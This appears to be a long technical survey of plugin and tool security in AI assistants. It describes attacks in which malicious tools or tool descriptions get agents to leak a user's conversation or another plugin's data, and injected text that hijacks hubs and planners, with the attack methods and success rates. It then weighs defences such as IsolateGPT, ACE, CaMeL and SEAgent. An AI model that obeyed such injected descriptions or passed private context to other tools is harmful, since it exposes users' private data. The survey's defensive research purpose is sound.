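One success in five attempts is also a low threshold. The median success rate for harvesting data from LangChain tools was 100% when the companion ran before the tool and 30% when it ran afterwards. For LlamaIndex tools, the medians were 80% and 60%, respectively. Results for individual tools varied even more, according to Li and colleagues' project website for *Les Dissonances*. Companions that ran after LangChain tools harvested data in 80% of attempts with a web search tool, 71% with an airport finder, 20% with a tool for running commands, and 0% with a tool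 for uploading data.

All these rates are for agents whose developer has already installed the malicious tool. Li and colleagues argue that this is realistic because outside contributors write many of the tools, frameworks encourage developers to import them in bundles, and some repositories accept tools without review. They don't estimate how often it happens. Once the tool is installed, keeping the tools' code separate may not help much, since their demonstration attacks also worked under IsolateGPT, a research system designed to run each tool in isolation.

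They reported the problems to LangChain and LlamaIndex and promised to post any replies on the project website. The site lists the success rates but no replies or fixes.

### Taking the conversation itself

In *ContextLeak*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to get the model to pass its context directly to a malicious tool. The tool collects either the user's current request, the earlier conversation or the list of installed tools. The attack depends entirely on the tool's name and description, which have to get the model both to choose the tool and to copy the context into the tool's input.

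The researchers trained a small language model, Qwen-3-8B, to write these descriptions by trial and error. They made 800 simulated users, each with a request, three rounds of earlier conversation and three to five harmless tools. In each of 300 training steps, the model wrote 512 names and descriptions, and an agent tried each of them on a simulated user. A description scored nothing if the agent ignored the tool. If the agent chose the tool, the description got one point, plus up to one more depending on how much of the context the agent had passed on. The resulting descriptions present the tool as a sensible first step that needs complete information to work properly, and they contain no obvious commands.

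The main test used 200 new simulated users. The similarity score below compares the text that the tool received with the original conversation:

similarity = 1 − (number of edits needed to turn one text into the other ÷ length of the longer text)

A score of 1 means a perfect copy. The researchers calculated it only for cases in which the agent chose the malicious tool.

| Model running the agent | Chose the malicious tool | Similarity to the earlier conversation |
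|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 89% | 0.85 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 77% | 0.83 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65% | 0.90 |
| GPT-5-mini | 65% | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.1 | 67% | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, in Claude Code | 22% | 0.77 |

Only the last row comes from a deployed product, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. The researchers connected it to 20 tools through MCP and made 100 attempts, using descriptions that they had trained against Qwen-3.5-9B and never against Claude. In the other rows, they ran the models in their own test agent, so the GPT results are not results for ChatGPT, which has its own instructions and protections.

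The rate of 22% is much lower than the others, but the cause isn't clear. Claude Sonnet 4.6 may be more careful, or Claude Code's instructions may help. The malicious tool also competed with far more tools than in the main test, and in a separate experiment Jia and colleagues found that the attack on tool lists became less effective as they added harmless tools. Leaking about one conversation in five would still be serious for a user, particularly since the tool got most of the conversation whenever Claude Code chose it. The researchers don't say whether they informed Anthropic.

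ContextLeak doesn't directly take another plugin's results. In most cases the agent called the malicious tool first and then called nothing else, so there were no results to take. Jia and colleagues leave taking such results to future work. But an earlier conversation can easily include information from other plugins. If the user asked yesterday about next week's meetings and continued the same conversation today, the history would include the assistant's answer, and the malicious tool would get the meetings without any call to the calendar.

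### Four agents with no isolation between tools

Pirch and colleagues studied four open-source agents that people run on their own computers: OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. They chose the most popular project of each of four types, including one built for security and one that puts an existing agent in a sandbox. They found that none of the four deliberately attempted an equivalent of the separate memory that an operating system gives each program. Tools that ran one after another shared the same context. Some separation could happen by accident when an agent summarized a long context, but this was not designed as a protection.

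The researchers also tested whether one skill could read another's data. In these agents, a skill is a set of instructions that may come with its own programs. They installed two skills, had one write a secret to a file and had the other try to retrieve it. The second skill retrieved the secret in OpenClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. The test did not apply to IronClaw, which lacked the necessary features. NemoClaw's sandbox surrounds the whole agent, so it protects the computer from the agent but does not separate the skills inside it.

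In the Lisbon example, the model copies data from its context into a call. The file test shows a different route, which applies to plugins that run code on the user's machine. It would not let a travel company read files on a calendar company's server. Pirch and colleagues also excluded hosted coding assistants, whose makers control the environment more tightly. Their finding about missing isolation therefore covers only four agents, although one of them, OpenClaw, had more than 360,000 stars on GitHub by May 2026. The researchers informed the developers of all four agents but do not report any fixes.

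### Do better models leak less?

The evidence is mixed on whether leaks become rarer as models get better at judging what a plugin needs. Li and colleagues repeated their hijacking test on LangChain tools with two other models. Companions that ran before the target succeeded in 75% of attempts with GPT-4o, 58% with GPT-OSS-120B and 26% with Llama-4-Scout. Llama-4-Scout, the weakest model, was the hardest to hijack largely because it often called tools in the wrong order or wrote invalid requests.

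Jia and colleagues saw a similar pattern and suggest that stronger models follow a malicious description more faithfully. Their results only partly support this. GPT-4.1 chose the malicious tool less often than the small Qwen-3.5-9B for all three kinds of context (the user's request, the earlier conversation and the list of tools). GPT-5.1 chose it less often for the first two, but more often for the list of tools.

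More capable models can also detect that something is wrong. When Pirch and colleagues asked IronClaw to reveal another user's secret, GPT-5.5 retrieved it but redacted it in the answer. Weaker models revealed it, one of them only after the researchers adapted the attack. However, the attack involving the two skills in OpenClaw worked with all four models they tried, including GPT-5.5. A model can refuse a request that looks like a privacy violation, but reading a file or passing data to a tool that seems helpful often looks like a normal part of a task.

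### Don't plugins need to share?

A natural objection is that shared context is the reason to use plugins in an assistant at all. If ChatGPT couldn't combine the calendar with the flight search, the user would have to compare dates by hand. Jia and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty with checking what goes into a tool call, since tools often need context for legitimate reasons and strict filtering could stop them from working.

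This is a good reason to let the model see both the meetings and the flights, but a weaker reason to send the meetings to the travel company, which can find the same flight from "Tuesday after 15:00" alone.

In other tasks the plugin needs the data. If the user asks an email plugin to send next week's schedule to a colleague, the email company has to receive the schedule. These cases are difficult because a malicious tool's description can make its request look just as reasonable. The location checker built by Li and colleagues is an example. People sometimes book flights from the wrong airport, and comparing the place they typed with their home address could catch the mistake. Some users would share their address for this and others wouldn't, but the model can fill it in without asking them.

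The objection doesn't apply to the attacks Rehberger demonstrated. Web pages don't need to be able to search a user's email, and a calendar and a flight search could work together without that ability. A plugin also doesn't need the data left over from every earlier call to do its job. Pirch and colleagues think it would be feasible to give each tool call a separate context with only the data it requires, but none of the four agents they studied did so.

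## What would keep plugins apart, and at what cost?

Web browsers had to solve a similar problem. They started with an access rule, the same-origin policy, which limits what a script from one site can read from another. This was not enough, so Chrome later added Site Isolation, which runs different sites in separate processes, each with its own memory. Phones also run each app separately. If an email app needs a photo from the gallery, it gets the photo through an interface that the operating system controls.

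Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to assistants and their plugins in *ISOLATEGPT*. They point out that it's harder there because plugins interact through natural language. A program can check which site a message came from, or whether a field contains a date, but can't reliably tell whether a paragraph contains a harmful instruction. Plugins also need more from outside their sandbox than most apps do, such as earlier parts of the conversation and help from other plugins.

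Browsers' existing protections don't carry over automatically. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that an assistant that operates the browser has its own conversation history, where information from several sites can end up together.

In the Lisbon example, the companies' servers are already separate, so what needs dividing is the model's context.

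### IsolateGPT: a separate model for each plugin

IsolateGPT gives each plugin its own instance of a language model, with its own memory, in a separate process called a spoke. A central hub receives the user's requests and connects the spokes. The hub also keeps a memory of the user's conversations across all plugins and uses a model, the planner, to choose the plugins for a task.

Models exchange messages only through operators. The hub and each spoke have their own operator, which is ordinary code that passes messages on according to fixed rules, so an injected instruction can't make it skip a check.

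For the Lisbon request, the process could go like this:

1. The hub's planner reads the request and the descriptions of the available plugins. It chooses the travel plugin for the task and the calendar plugin to assist it.
2. The hub's operator starts a travel spoke. With the user's permission, it passes on the request and any stored details the spoke needs, such as the user's home city.
3. The travel spoke's model sees that it needs the user's events. It has a list of functions that plugins in the store offer, but it can't see which plugins the user has installed. Its operator asks the hub for the event-listing function, and the user approves.
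4. The hub's operator sends back the format for a request and the format for a reply. It identifies the calendar spoke by a temporary identifier instead of the plugin's name.
5. The travel spoke's operator sends a request in that format, containing the first and last day of the week. The user approves again, and the calendar spoke gets the events from the calendar company's server.
6. The calendar spoke's reply returns through the hub, after a third approval. The travel spoke can now search for suitable flights.

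The temporary identifier stops a plugin from faking a collaboration that the hub never set up. The operators also drop any message that doesn't fit the agreed format. They may be able to check dates, whole numbers and web addresses automatically, but the user has to judge free text.

The reply format therefore matters a lot. If the calendar plugin returns only a list of free times, the appointment with the lawyer stays in the calendar spoke. If it returns full event descriptions and the user approves, the travel spoke's model has both the appointment and the travel company's description in its context. The same mixture caused trouble before, but here the user has had a chance to prevent it.

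The hub can avoid this exchange if neither plugin needs the other's data. It starts a "vanilla" spoke, which has a model but no plugin, and this spoke requests information from both plugins and combines the answers. For the Lisbon trip, the vanilla spoke could request all flights that week and compare them with the meetings itself. This happens only if the planner determines that the travel plugin doesn't need the calendar.

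The permission dialogs warn users about requests that were not in the hub's plan, such as the travel spoke asking for the user's email. Users can approve an exchange once, for a session or permanently, but they can't permanently approve irreversible actions such as sending an email or buying a ticket.

### What IsolateGPT stopped

Wu and colleagues compared IsolateGPT with VanillaGPT, a system they built with the same features but no isolation. Both used GPT-4. They ran 1,598 attacks, most from InjecAgent, a collection of tests in which a plugin returns text containing malicious instructions. They added 544 attacks that try to steal data stored by the assistant itself.

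The table combines their narrower categories, weighted by the number of attacks in each:

| Aim of the attack | Number of attacks | Succeeded in VanillaGPT | Led to a permission dialog in IsolateGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make another plugin do something harmful | 510 | 23% | 6% |
| Steal another plugin's data | 544 | 34% | 15% |
| Steal data stored by the assistant | 544 | 3% | 2% |
| All attacks | 1,598 | 20.2% | 7.6% |

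An attack in IsolateGPT could succeed only if the user approved it in a dialog that contained a warning. The success rate would be 0% if the user refused every time and up to 7.6% if the user approved every time. The researchers assumed that users would refuse, but they didn't test this with people. The low figures for stored data are also weak evidence of safety, because many of the attacks asked for data under names that the assistant's memory didn't use.

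One of their case studies closely resembles the Lisbon example. A user tells a health plugin about recent heart surgery, high blood pressure and asthma in order to book an appointment, then asks for a flight from Irvine to Paris. The travel plugin's description calls for any personal information already on record. VanillaGPT put the medical conditions into the flight booking, even though neither plugin was malicious. IsolateGPT prompted the user for permission to share their personal information, and the user refused. The booking failed because it lacked a name and email address, so the user had to type them in again.

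### What isolation cost

IsolateGPT took less than 30% longer than VanillaGPT on 75.73% of the test queries. That sounds cheap, but 42 of the 103 queries didn't use a plugin at all. The average times show where the cost lies:

| Type of task | Queries | VanillaGPT | IsolateGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plugin | 42 | 19.5 seconds | 21.4 seconds |
| One plugin | 20 | 32.0 seconds | 39.2 seconds |
| Several plugins | 20 | 30.3 seconds | 65.3 seconds |
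| Several plugins working together | 21 | 24.7 seconds | 49.3 seconds |

Tasks that use several plugins need isolation most, and they took about twice as long. The extra time went mostly to planning, which each spoke repeats, and to fetching data from memory. These times don't include users deciding on permissions, because the researchers had the system grant every permission automatically. But they do include starting each spoke from scratch every time, which a real product could avoid. IsolateGPT also cost 1.85 times as much to run on a sample of the queries.

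Wu and colleagues found no loss of functionality. Both systems got 95% to 100% of the plugin tasks right. But some tasks were very simple. In the test with several plugins, each plugin typed one letter of the alphabet.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results with more realistic tools. On tasks that needed two tools, an unprotected agent made 79% of the tool calls correctly and IsolateGPT made 37%. IsolateGPT also wrongly flagged 18% of these harmless tasks as attacks. The researchers tested IsolateGPT against their own competing system, and they had to rewrite the benchmark's conversations as single requests. Even so, a drop of 42 percentage points is hard to reconcile with no loss of functionality.

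IsolateGPT is also not designed to stop attacks within a single plugin. If a malicious email takes over the email spoke, IsolateGPT is meant to keep the damage there, but the email plugin's own messages are still exposed. It doesn't protect against direct calls either, because they never reach the hub.

### Attacks on the hub

The hub's model still reads text that plugin developers write. Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, showed three ways to exploit this, using two plugins that estimate taxi fares:

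- One plugin's output claimed that all fare calculators were compromised. IsolateGPT stopped before asking the other plugin and reported a vague technical problem.
- One plugin's output contained instructions that its own spoke repeated to the hub. The hub's model then showed the user an inflated fare for the competitor.
- One plugin's description told the planner to leave out the competitor, and the planner did so. The user saw only one fare.

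The inflated fare is a particular problem for IsolateGPT because Wu and colleagues had used a very similar attack to show that isolation works. The malicious instruction stayed in its spoke in their version, but in the later one it left the spoke as an ordinary reply, which no rule stopped the hub from reading. These are demonstrations of single attacks, so they don't show how often such an attack would succeed.

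Ji and colleagues did measure a related weakness by putting malicious instructions in a database from which the assistant retrieves information. When the hub's model read the retrieved text, between 43% and 55% of attacks succeeded, depending on the type of harm, compared with between 3% and 6% when a spoke read it. The successful attacks on spokes were on those without a plugin of their own, because IsolateGPT didn't properly check which tools those spokes were calling.

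### ACE: make the plan before looking at the plugins

ACE deals with these attacks by writing the plan before any plugin can influence it. The planner sees only the user's request. It doesn't know which plugins are installed, so it invents the functions it would like to have and writes a short program with them. For the Lisbon request, a simplified program might be:

```python
events = ListEvents("next week")
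free = FindFreeTime(events)
flights = SearchFlights(to="Lisbon", when=free)
```

Another model then looks for installed plugins that can do the work of `ListEvents` and the other functions. It compares each function with each plugin separately, so a travel plugin's description can't make it ignore a competitor. If several combinations of plugins would work, ACE chooses the one that needs the fewest privileges, such as access to files or the network.

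Before running the program, ACE checks where data would go. The user labels the sources of data, and each plugin has a clearance. If the labels are sets of categories, the rule for sending data to a plugin is:

labels of input 1 ∪ labels of input 2 ∪ … ⊆ clearance of the plugin

The plugin must have clearance for every category of data in its inputs. Suppose `events` has the label "calendar" and the travel plugin has clearance only for "travel". The value `free` comes from `events`, so it also gets the "calendar" label. ACE would reject the program before the program contacted either company.

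This prevents the lawyer appointment from reaching the travel company, but it also blocks "Tuesday after 15:00". If the user clears the travel plugin for calendar data, both can reach the company, because the label records where the data came from, not how much it reveals. A program that requested all of the week's flights and did the comparison with calendar events inside ACE would pass the check. But the planner would have to write that program, and if no permitted combination exists, ACE stops with an error.

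When the program runs, each plugin works in its own container, a closed environment with only the privileges it needs. ACE treats a plugin's output as data and never shows it to a model, so an instruction in a hotel review would only be stored as text in a variable.

In 1,054 InjecAgent tests, no attack got ACE to call the attacker's plugin. The best pair of models chose the right plugins and ran them successfully in 75.2% of cases. When a single model did all the planning, the success rate was between 47% and 68%. Most of the failures came from matching invented functions to real plugins. Li, Mallick and colleagues give no equivalent figure for an unprotected assistant, so it's unclear how many of the failures ACE causes.

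The need for labels is a bigger practical problem, because ACE won't detect a leak if users forget a label or choose the wrong one. ACE also handles only single requests, so it couldn't yet support an ordinary conversation in which the user asks for flights and then says "book the second one".

### CaMeL: record where each piece of data came from

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, also writes a program before it reads any outside text. It uses two models, an arrangement Willison had proposed as the "dual LLM" pattern. The privileged model receives the user's request and writes the program. The quarantined model reads untrusted text, such as calendar events or web pages, but can't call tools.

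This lets CaMeL's quarantined model do things that are difficult in ACE, such as working out from a messy calendar entry when a meeting ends. If the entry contains a hidden instruction, the model's answer may be wrong, but the instruction can't add a new tool call to the program.

A separate piece of software, the interpreter, runs the program and keeps a record for every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, the record contains the value's sources and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter can run a policy, a small function that receives the call, its inputs and their records, and allows or denies the call. In the Lisbon example, a policy could let the flight search receive a date and time from the calendar but no other text. This is more precise than a single "calendar" label, but someone has to write the policy.

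Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL with five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. They used AgentDojo, a set of simulated email, banking, chat and travel tasks, and divided each task among several agents. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% succeeded when each agent used it. The difference varied widely between models. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%, while no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL. The researchers warn that stronger attacks adapted to GPT-5.5 might still work.

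The remaining 0.2% came from a gap between agents. In a demonstration, an agent fetched information about job applicants from a database that also contained a malicious instruction. CaMeL correctly treated the fetched information as untrusted data, but the main agent then put a summary of it into a request to a third agent, which handled messages. The third agent treated the whole request as an instruction from its user and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

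Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data, which reduced successful attacks to zero. The fix requires every agent to run the modified interpreter. This would be hard to arrange if the travel company used its own model on its own server, since the platform can't control how that model processes a request.

On 112 multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. The separate channels reduced it by another 3.2 points on average and by less than one point for those two models. These losses may therefore keep shrinking as models improve. Developers also have to describe exactly what each tool returns, because the privileged model must write code to handle a reply that it won't see.

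These tests, which used no data-flow policies, show that CaMeL can stop attackers from changing the plan, but not that it can keep the lawyer out of a flight search. Ji and colleagues use a smart lock to demonstrate a related problem. The owner asks the agent to let in a daughter whose ID is in a recent message, and the attacker has added a false ID to that message. CaMeL follows the correct plan and lets in the attacker. A policy based on the source of the ID wouldn't help much, because the real ID is in the same message. Policies don't solve the general problem either. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), attacks using false data still succeeded in 23.1% of tests against CaMeL with policies, compared with 49.1% against an undefended agent.

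### SEAgent: fixed rules for each path

SEAgent, by Ji and colleagues, instead lets the agent plan as it goes, but checks each tool call against rules that the agent can't change. This is mandatory access control, in which rules apply to the whole system and neither programs nor their users can override them. Under ordinary access control, the owner of a file decides who can read it.

SEAgent gives each tool five labels: what it acts on; whether it reads, writes or executes; how sensitive the action is; how far to trust its output; and whether that output is personal. As the agent works, SEAgent draws a graph of which tools, databases and agents have passed information to each other. Before each call, it looks for a rule that matches a path in the graph. The rule can allow the call, deny it or ask the user. If no rule matches, the call goes ahead.

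The researchers wrote four rules for their tests, all of which deny calls. One denies a call that changes something important after the agent has used an untrusted outside source. Another stops the agent from using the email tool after it has read highly sensitive personal data.

In the Lisbon example, none of these rules would stop the model from mentioning the lawyer in a flight search, because the search doesn't change anything and isn't an email. But they could stop the user from booking a flight, because a booking changes something important and follows a search of an outside source. An administrator could solve the first problem by adding a rule about calendar data, and the second by labelling the travel plugin as trusted. SEAgent depends on people getting these rules and labels right, with a model suggesting the labels for them to check.

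No attacks succeeded against SEAgent on InjecAgent or AgentDojo. On AgentDojo, 39.1% of attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent and 0.8% against IsolateGPT. SEAgent mistakenly blocked only two harmless tasks, both because the agent had used Wikipedia, which was labeled "untrusted".

SEAgent's memory system reduced usefulness only slightly on average, with the share of correct tool calls falling from 73% to 68%. But on tasks with two tools, like the Lisbon request, the share fell from 74% to 50%. The memory system also increased the time for these tasks from 1.8 to 5.6 seconds. Ji and colleagues attribute the extra time largely to the short conversations in this benchmark, and in longer multi-agent tasks SEAgent took about as long as an unprotected system.

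### How the designs compare

| Design | What it separates | What decides whether data can flow | What the user must approve | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IsolateGPT | Each plugin's model and memory | The hub's code, with the user's permission | Sharing between plugins, data leaving the system and irreversible actions | About twice the time for several plugins; 1.85 times the running cost |
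| ACE | Planning from plugin descriptions and outputs | A check of the whole program against labels | No individual calls, but the user labels data in advance | 24.8% of tasks failed in the best setup, with no baseline |
| CaMeL | The planning model from untrusted text | The interpreter, using policies | Nothing in the 2026 tests, which had no policies | 21.6 points fewer tasks completed; 13.4 with the two strongest models |
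| SEAgent | Forbidden paths between labelled tools | Rules matched against a graph | Only calls with an "ask" rule; the tests had none | Correct tool calls fell from 73% to 68% with memory on |

The percentages come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the designs. The designs also protect against different attackers. CaMeL treats tool descriptions as trusted, and SEAgent assumes that tools come from a trusted supplier, so both mainly defend against outsiders who put text where a benign plugin will read it.

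A dishonest travel company is a different threat because it writes its own plugin's description. IsolateGPT keeps the company's instructions away from the calendar spoke, but its planner reads plugin descriptions, so it relies on someone reviewing them. ACE is the only one of the four whose planner doesn't read plugin descriptions. It is therefore the best match for an open plugin store, though it is also the furthest from a usable assistant because it handles only one request at a time.

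### Approval fatigue

A permission dialog works only if people read it. In IsolateGPT, the exchange between the travel and calendar spokes could require three approvals before the assistant had found a flight. Users can avoid this by saving their choices, but a permanent permission between two plugins also covers later exchanges that the user might have refused.

Reports from users of coding agents suggest that people quickly look for ways to avoid approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, an action was approved automatically, for example because the user had turned off all prompts. Users who left prompts on could have to answer hundreds in a session.

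In 31 cases the prompt didn't tell the user enough. For example, it might show a short command to run a setup script but not what the script would do, so a user who approved the command was approving code they hadn't seen. These are reports of things that went wrong, so they can't show how often people approve harmful actions in general. But they cast doubt on the IsolateGPT test's assumption that users will refuse whenever they should.

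Frequent approval doesn't necessarily mean that people trust the agent, either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people may approve requests out of habit, tiredness or pressure to finish the work. Participants also found that agents did more than they were asked to do, while staying within their permissions.

Better permission prompts could help. A dialog that reads only "Allow flight search?" omits the important fact that the search contains a calendar entry. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes showing users how an action combines with earlier ones, so that they can see the consequence of the whole sequence.

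Other designs try to ask for approval less often. *SPIDES* (2026) describes a system of the same name that tracks information in browser agents. The system needed an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for a competitor called SOPGuard. But SOPGuard checks flows between websites, so it can miss attacks within a single site.

It's also possible to block risky actions without asking the user. *Flowsh* (2026) describes a command-line tool for agents that tracks the flow of information. With approval requests turned off, no attack succeeded, even when the researchers gave the attacker full control of the model's output after an injection. The tool also completed more tasks than the other defences that stopped every attack. With approvals turned on, it can ask the user about a particular risk, such as a program that might leak confidential data. Asking only in such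 cases seems more promising than asking about every exchange, because people get fewer prompts and have more reason to read them.

### Has any assistant adopted these designs?

No major assistant is publicly known to use a full version of any of these designs for its plugins. Google has come closest, with the agent in its Chrome browser. Google says the agent's main model is "inherently vulnerable" to prompt injection because it reads web pages and decides what to do next. Google therefore added a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which it says was partly inspired by the dual LLM pattern and CaMeL.

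According to Google Cloud, the critic receives only metadata about the proposed action, such as its type, and can block the action if it doesn't serve the user's goal. A malicious page can't easily influence the critic because the critic doesn't receive the page's content. Chrome also extends Site Isolation by limiting the agent to websites relevant to the task.

Chrome's design borrows the idea of keeping untrusted text away from a trusted model, but it doesn't go as far as CaMeL, where the planning model never sees untrusted text and ordinary software enforces the plan. Chrome's planning model does see untrusted text, and a separate critic model judges the result. The critic could be very good at this, but it still relies on judgement rather than a fixed rule.

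IsolateGPT's code is public, and developers can use it as an add-on for LlamaIndex, a framework for building agents. But publishing a design doesn't mean that people use it, and none of the four agents that Pirch and colleagues studied was designed to keep its tools' contexts apart. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, do find that researchers' recent designs increasingly build boundaries into the structure of the system instead of relying on instructions to the model.

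## Why can a client reach a back end without the platform?

ChatGPT reaches the calendar company's back end over the public internet, and other programs can usually reach it the same way. IsolateGPT, CaMeL and the other designs control what happens inside the assistant, so they don't affect requests that bypass it.

Any intermediary can check or refuse only the traffic that passes through it. Anderson's reference monitor had to run on every access. An operating system can come close to that on one computer because it controls how programs reach files. ChatGPT doesn't control the calendar company's network connection, so it checks each call it sends but no others. In the Lisbon example, only a check at the calendar company's end could cover every request for next week's meetings.

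Let P be the set of requests the platform would allow, and B the set of requests the back end accepts.

requests that succeed through the platform = P ∩ B

requests that succeed as direct calls = B

requests that succeed only as direct calls = B − P

The last set contains every request that the back end accepts but the platform would have refused. If it is empty, a direct caller can't do anything that was impossible through ChatGPT, although ChatGPT still won't log the call. The size of the set depends mostly on what the back end requires a caller to present.

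### No authentication

If a back end requires no credential, a direct caller can get whatever it offers to ChatGPT. For a weather plugin, that means only forecasts, but a calendar plugin could expose users' events. If the developer has the model include the user's email address in each request, and the back end looks up events by that address, anyone who sends the address gets the events. If the plugin can also delete events, so can the caller.

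Yan and colleagues tested whether plugins' back ends would answer requests sent from outside OpenAI. Some returned valid data even though their manifests listed authentication as required. The researchers excluded error messages and other meaningless replies, so these back ends were serving an outside client. The replies didn't necessarily expose private data, since many plugins handle only public information.

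Yan and colleagues describe two possible harms besides the exposure of private data, though they did not report seeing either happen. An attacker could overload a server by repeatedly calling its most demanding operations. A company could also build someone else's back end into its own product without permission, leaving the original developer to pay for the computing.

### One token shared by all users

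A developer can instead require a shared token, which identifies ChatGPT as the caller but not the individual user. The token keeps out casual visitors, but anyone with a copy of it looks like ChatGPT to the back end.

The back end has to get the user's identity from something else in the request. If it relies on ChatGPT to supply the right name, a direct caller with the token can supply any name and could read every plugin user's calendar.

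Yan and colleagues found that some back ends returned data when a request included a token published in the plugin's own manifest. Ren observed that these tokens did not change over time or between conversations, so a copied token could remain useful for a long time. The developer would also have trouble investigating misuse, because genuine calls and calls made with a copied token would carry the same token.

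### A valid token for each user

With OAuth, each access token belongs to one user. If the calendar back end checks tokens properly, a caller who presents one user's token gets only that user's events. The caller may well be that user, connecting through a different assistant or a small script.

The token carries scopes but not the user's ChatGPT settings. Suppose the user lets the calendar plugin read and create events, and sets ChatGPT to ask before making changes. The token includes permission to create events, but the instruction to ask first exists only in ChatGPT, so another client with an equivalent token could add a meeting without asking.

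The damage someone else could do with a plugin's token depends on how broad its scopes are. Ren examined the scopes in the manifests of plugins that used OAuth and found that 47.9% left the scope blank or didn't specify it. Another 12.7% requested broad access, such as permission to use every function of the interface. One plugin requested permission to read, write and keep its access while the user was offline. Such a plugin might only do one small task at a time through ChatGPT, but a direct caller with its token could use everything the scope allowed.

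### A token stolen from the intermediary

Separate tokens protect users from each other only if a thief can't steal them all at once. An intermediary that connects many customers to a service has to store many tokens, which makes it an attractive target.

Businesses had connected Drift, an AI chat agent owned by the sales software company Salesloft, to the Salesforce accounts where they kept customer records, and Drift held OAuth tokens for those connections. In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report Google's finding that, from at least 8 to 18 August 2025, an attacker used stolen Drift tokens to query these accounts directly and export large amounts of data. According to The Hacker News (2025), Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected.

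The attacker counted records of several types, then retrieved details of users and support cases. Google believes the main aim was to find more credentials. The attacker searched the stolen data for passwords, access keys for Amazon's cloud service and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage company. If a customer had pasted a password into a support request, the attacker could therefore have used it to get into the customer's other systems.

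Salesforce received valid tokens and answered the queries. Larsen and colleagues state that the problem did not come from a vulnerability in Salesforce's core platform. Any limits that existed only in Drift's own software could not have helped, because the queries didn't pass through it.

The attacker deleted the query jobs, but Salesforce's logs survived, so customers could still check them for signs of theft. Google listed 20 IP addresses connected to the attack, and 18 of them were exit points of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

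On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens for Salesforce. Eight days later, Google reported that the attacker had also used tokens from Drift's email integration to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. It advised Drift customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised.

Assistant platforms store similar credentials. OpenAI keeps access tokens only briefly, but it must also keep longer-lasting refresh credentials so that users don't have to keep signing in.

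Some of OpenAI's stored credentials cover a whole company. With one type of plugin, called an admin-managed sync app, an administrator authorises OpenAI to index the company's documents. OpenAI copies the permissions from the document service and applies them when an employee searches, so employees find only files they are allowed to see. Someone who stole the administrator's credential and used it directly at the document service would bypass this check and could read whatever the credential allowed.

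### Which platform controls survive a direct call?

Most controls OpenAI offers depend on ChatGPT sending the request. The table shows what happens to each control when another client sends the request.

| Control | What it does in ChatGPT | Does it survive a direct call? | What could still protect the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Asks the user before some or all actions | No | An approval step run by the plugin's developer, such as Zapier's |
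| Moderation | Screens tool calls for harmful or suspicious content | No | The developer's own screening |
| Parameter constraints | Limit what the model can put in an input | No | The same limits on the back end |
| Rate limits | Group ChatGPT's requests together and slow them down | No | The developer's own limits |
| Logs | Record the request and the response | No | The back end's logs |
| Administrator switches | Turn plugins or actions off for some or all staff | Only for the token that OpenAI holds | Closing the user's account or revoking tokens at the service |
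| Token scopes | Limit what ChatGPT can ask the back end to do | Yes, if the back end checks them | The same check |

ChatGPT slows down when a service signals that it is receiving too many requests, but OpenAI says it can't see or control a customer's other use of that service. A script that sends thousands of requests directly to the service wouldn't slow ChatGPT down unless the service started rejecting ChatGPT's requests too.

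Logs have a similar gap. OpenAI records all plugin calls made through ChatGPT in a log that companies can export. An entry can identify the user, the plugin and the conversation, and include what ChatGPT sent and received. A company investigating a leak could use the log to check whether it happened through ChatGPT. But if someone had used a stolen token to call the calendar back end directly, the export would not include those calls, and an investigator who relied on it might conclude that nothing had happened.

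Administrator switches are a partial exception. When an administrator turns a plugin off, OpenAI can revoke and delete the credentials it holds for that plugin, so a stolen copy should stop working. The switch doesn't affect a token that an employee obtained through another assistant. Even within ChatGPT, some controls leave existing connections in place. For example, a company can ask OpenAI to restrict certain plugins to accounts on the company's own domain, but this doesn't automatically disconnect accounts that employees have already linked.

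### An email rule that applies only in ChatGPT

Parameter constraints are the clearest example, because they work well inside ChatGPT. They let administrators restrict the values the model can put in a tool call. In OpenAI's main example, administrators limit the `to:` field of an email plugin's `send_email` action to addresses in approved domains. Similar rules can control who receives shared files or which GitHub repositories the model can read.

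Suppose a company lets ChatGPT send email only to addresses ending in `@company.example`, and an employee asks it to summarise a web page. The page contains a hidden instruction to email next week's meetings to a stranger. Even if the model follows the instruction and writes the tool call, ChatGPT's ordinary software rejects the address, which is a much stronger protection than asking the model to be careful.

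Now suppose the employee connects the same email server to another assistant:

1. The employee signs in, and the other assistant receives a token with permission to send email.
2. It reads the same web page and writes the same tool call.
3. It has no rule about recipients, so it sends the call to the email back end.
4. The back end checks the token, the scope and the format of the address. Everything is valid, so it sends the email.

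The administrator's rule worked as designed. It made ChatGPT block requests involving outside addresses, but it didn't change what the back end would accept. To cover both assistants, the company would also need to apply the rule in its email system.

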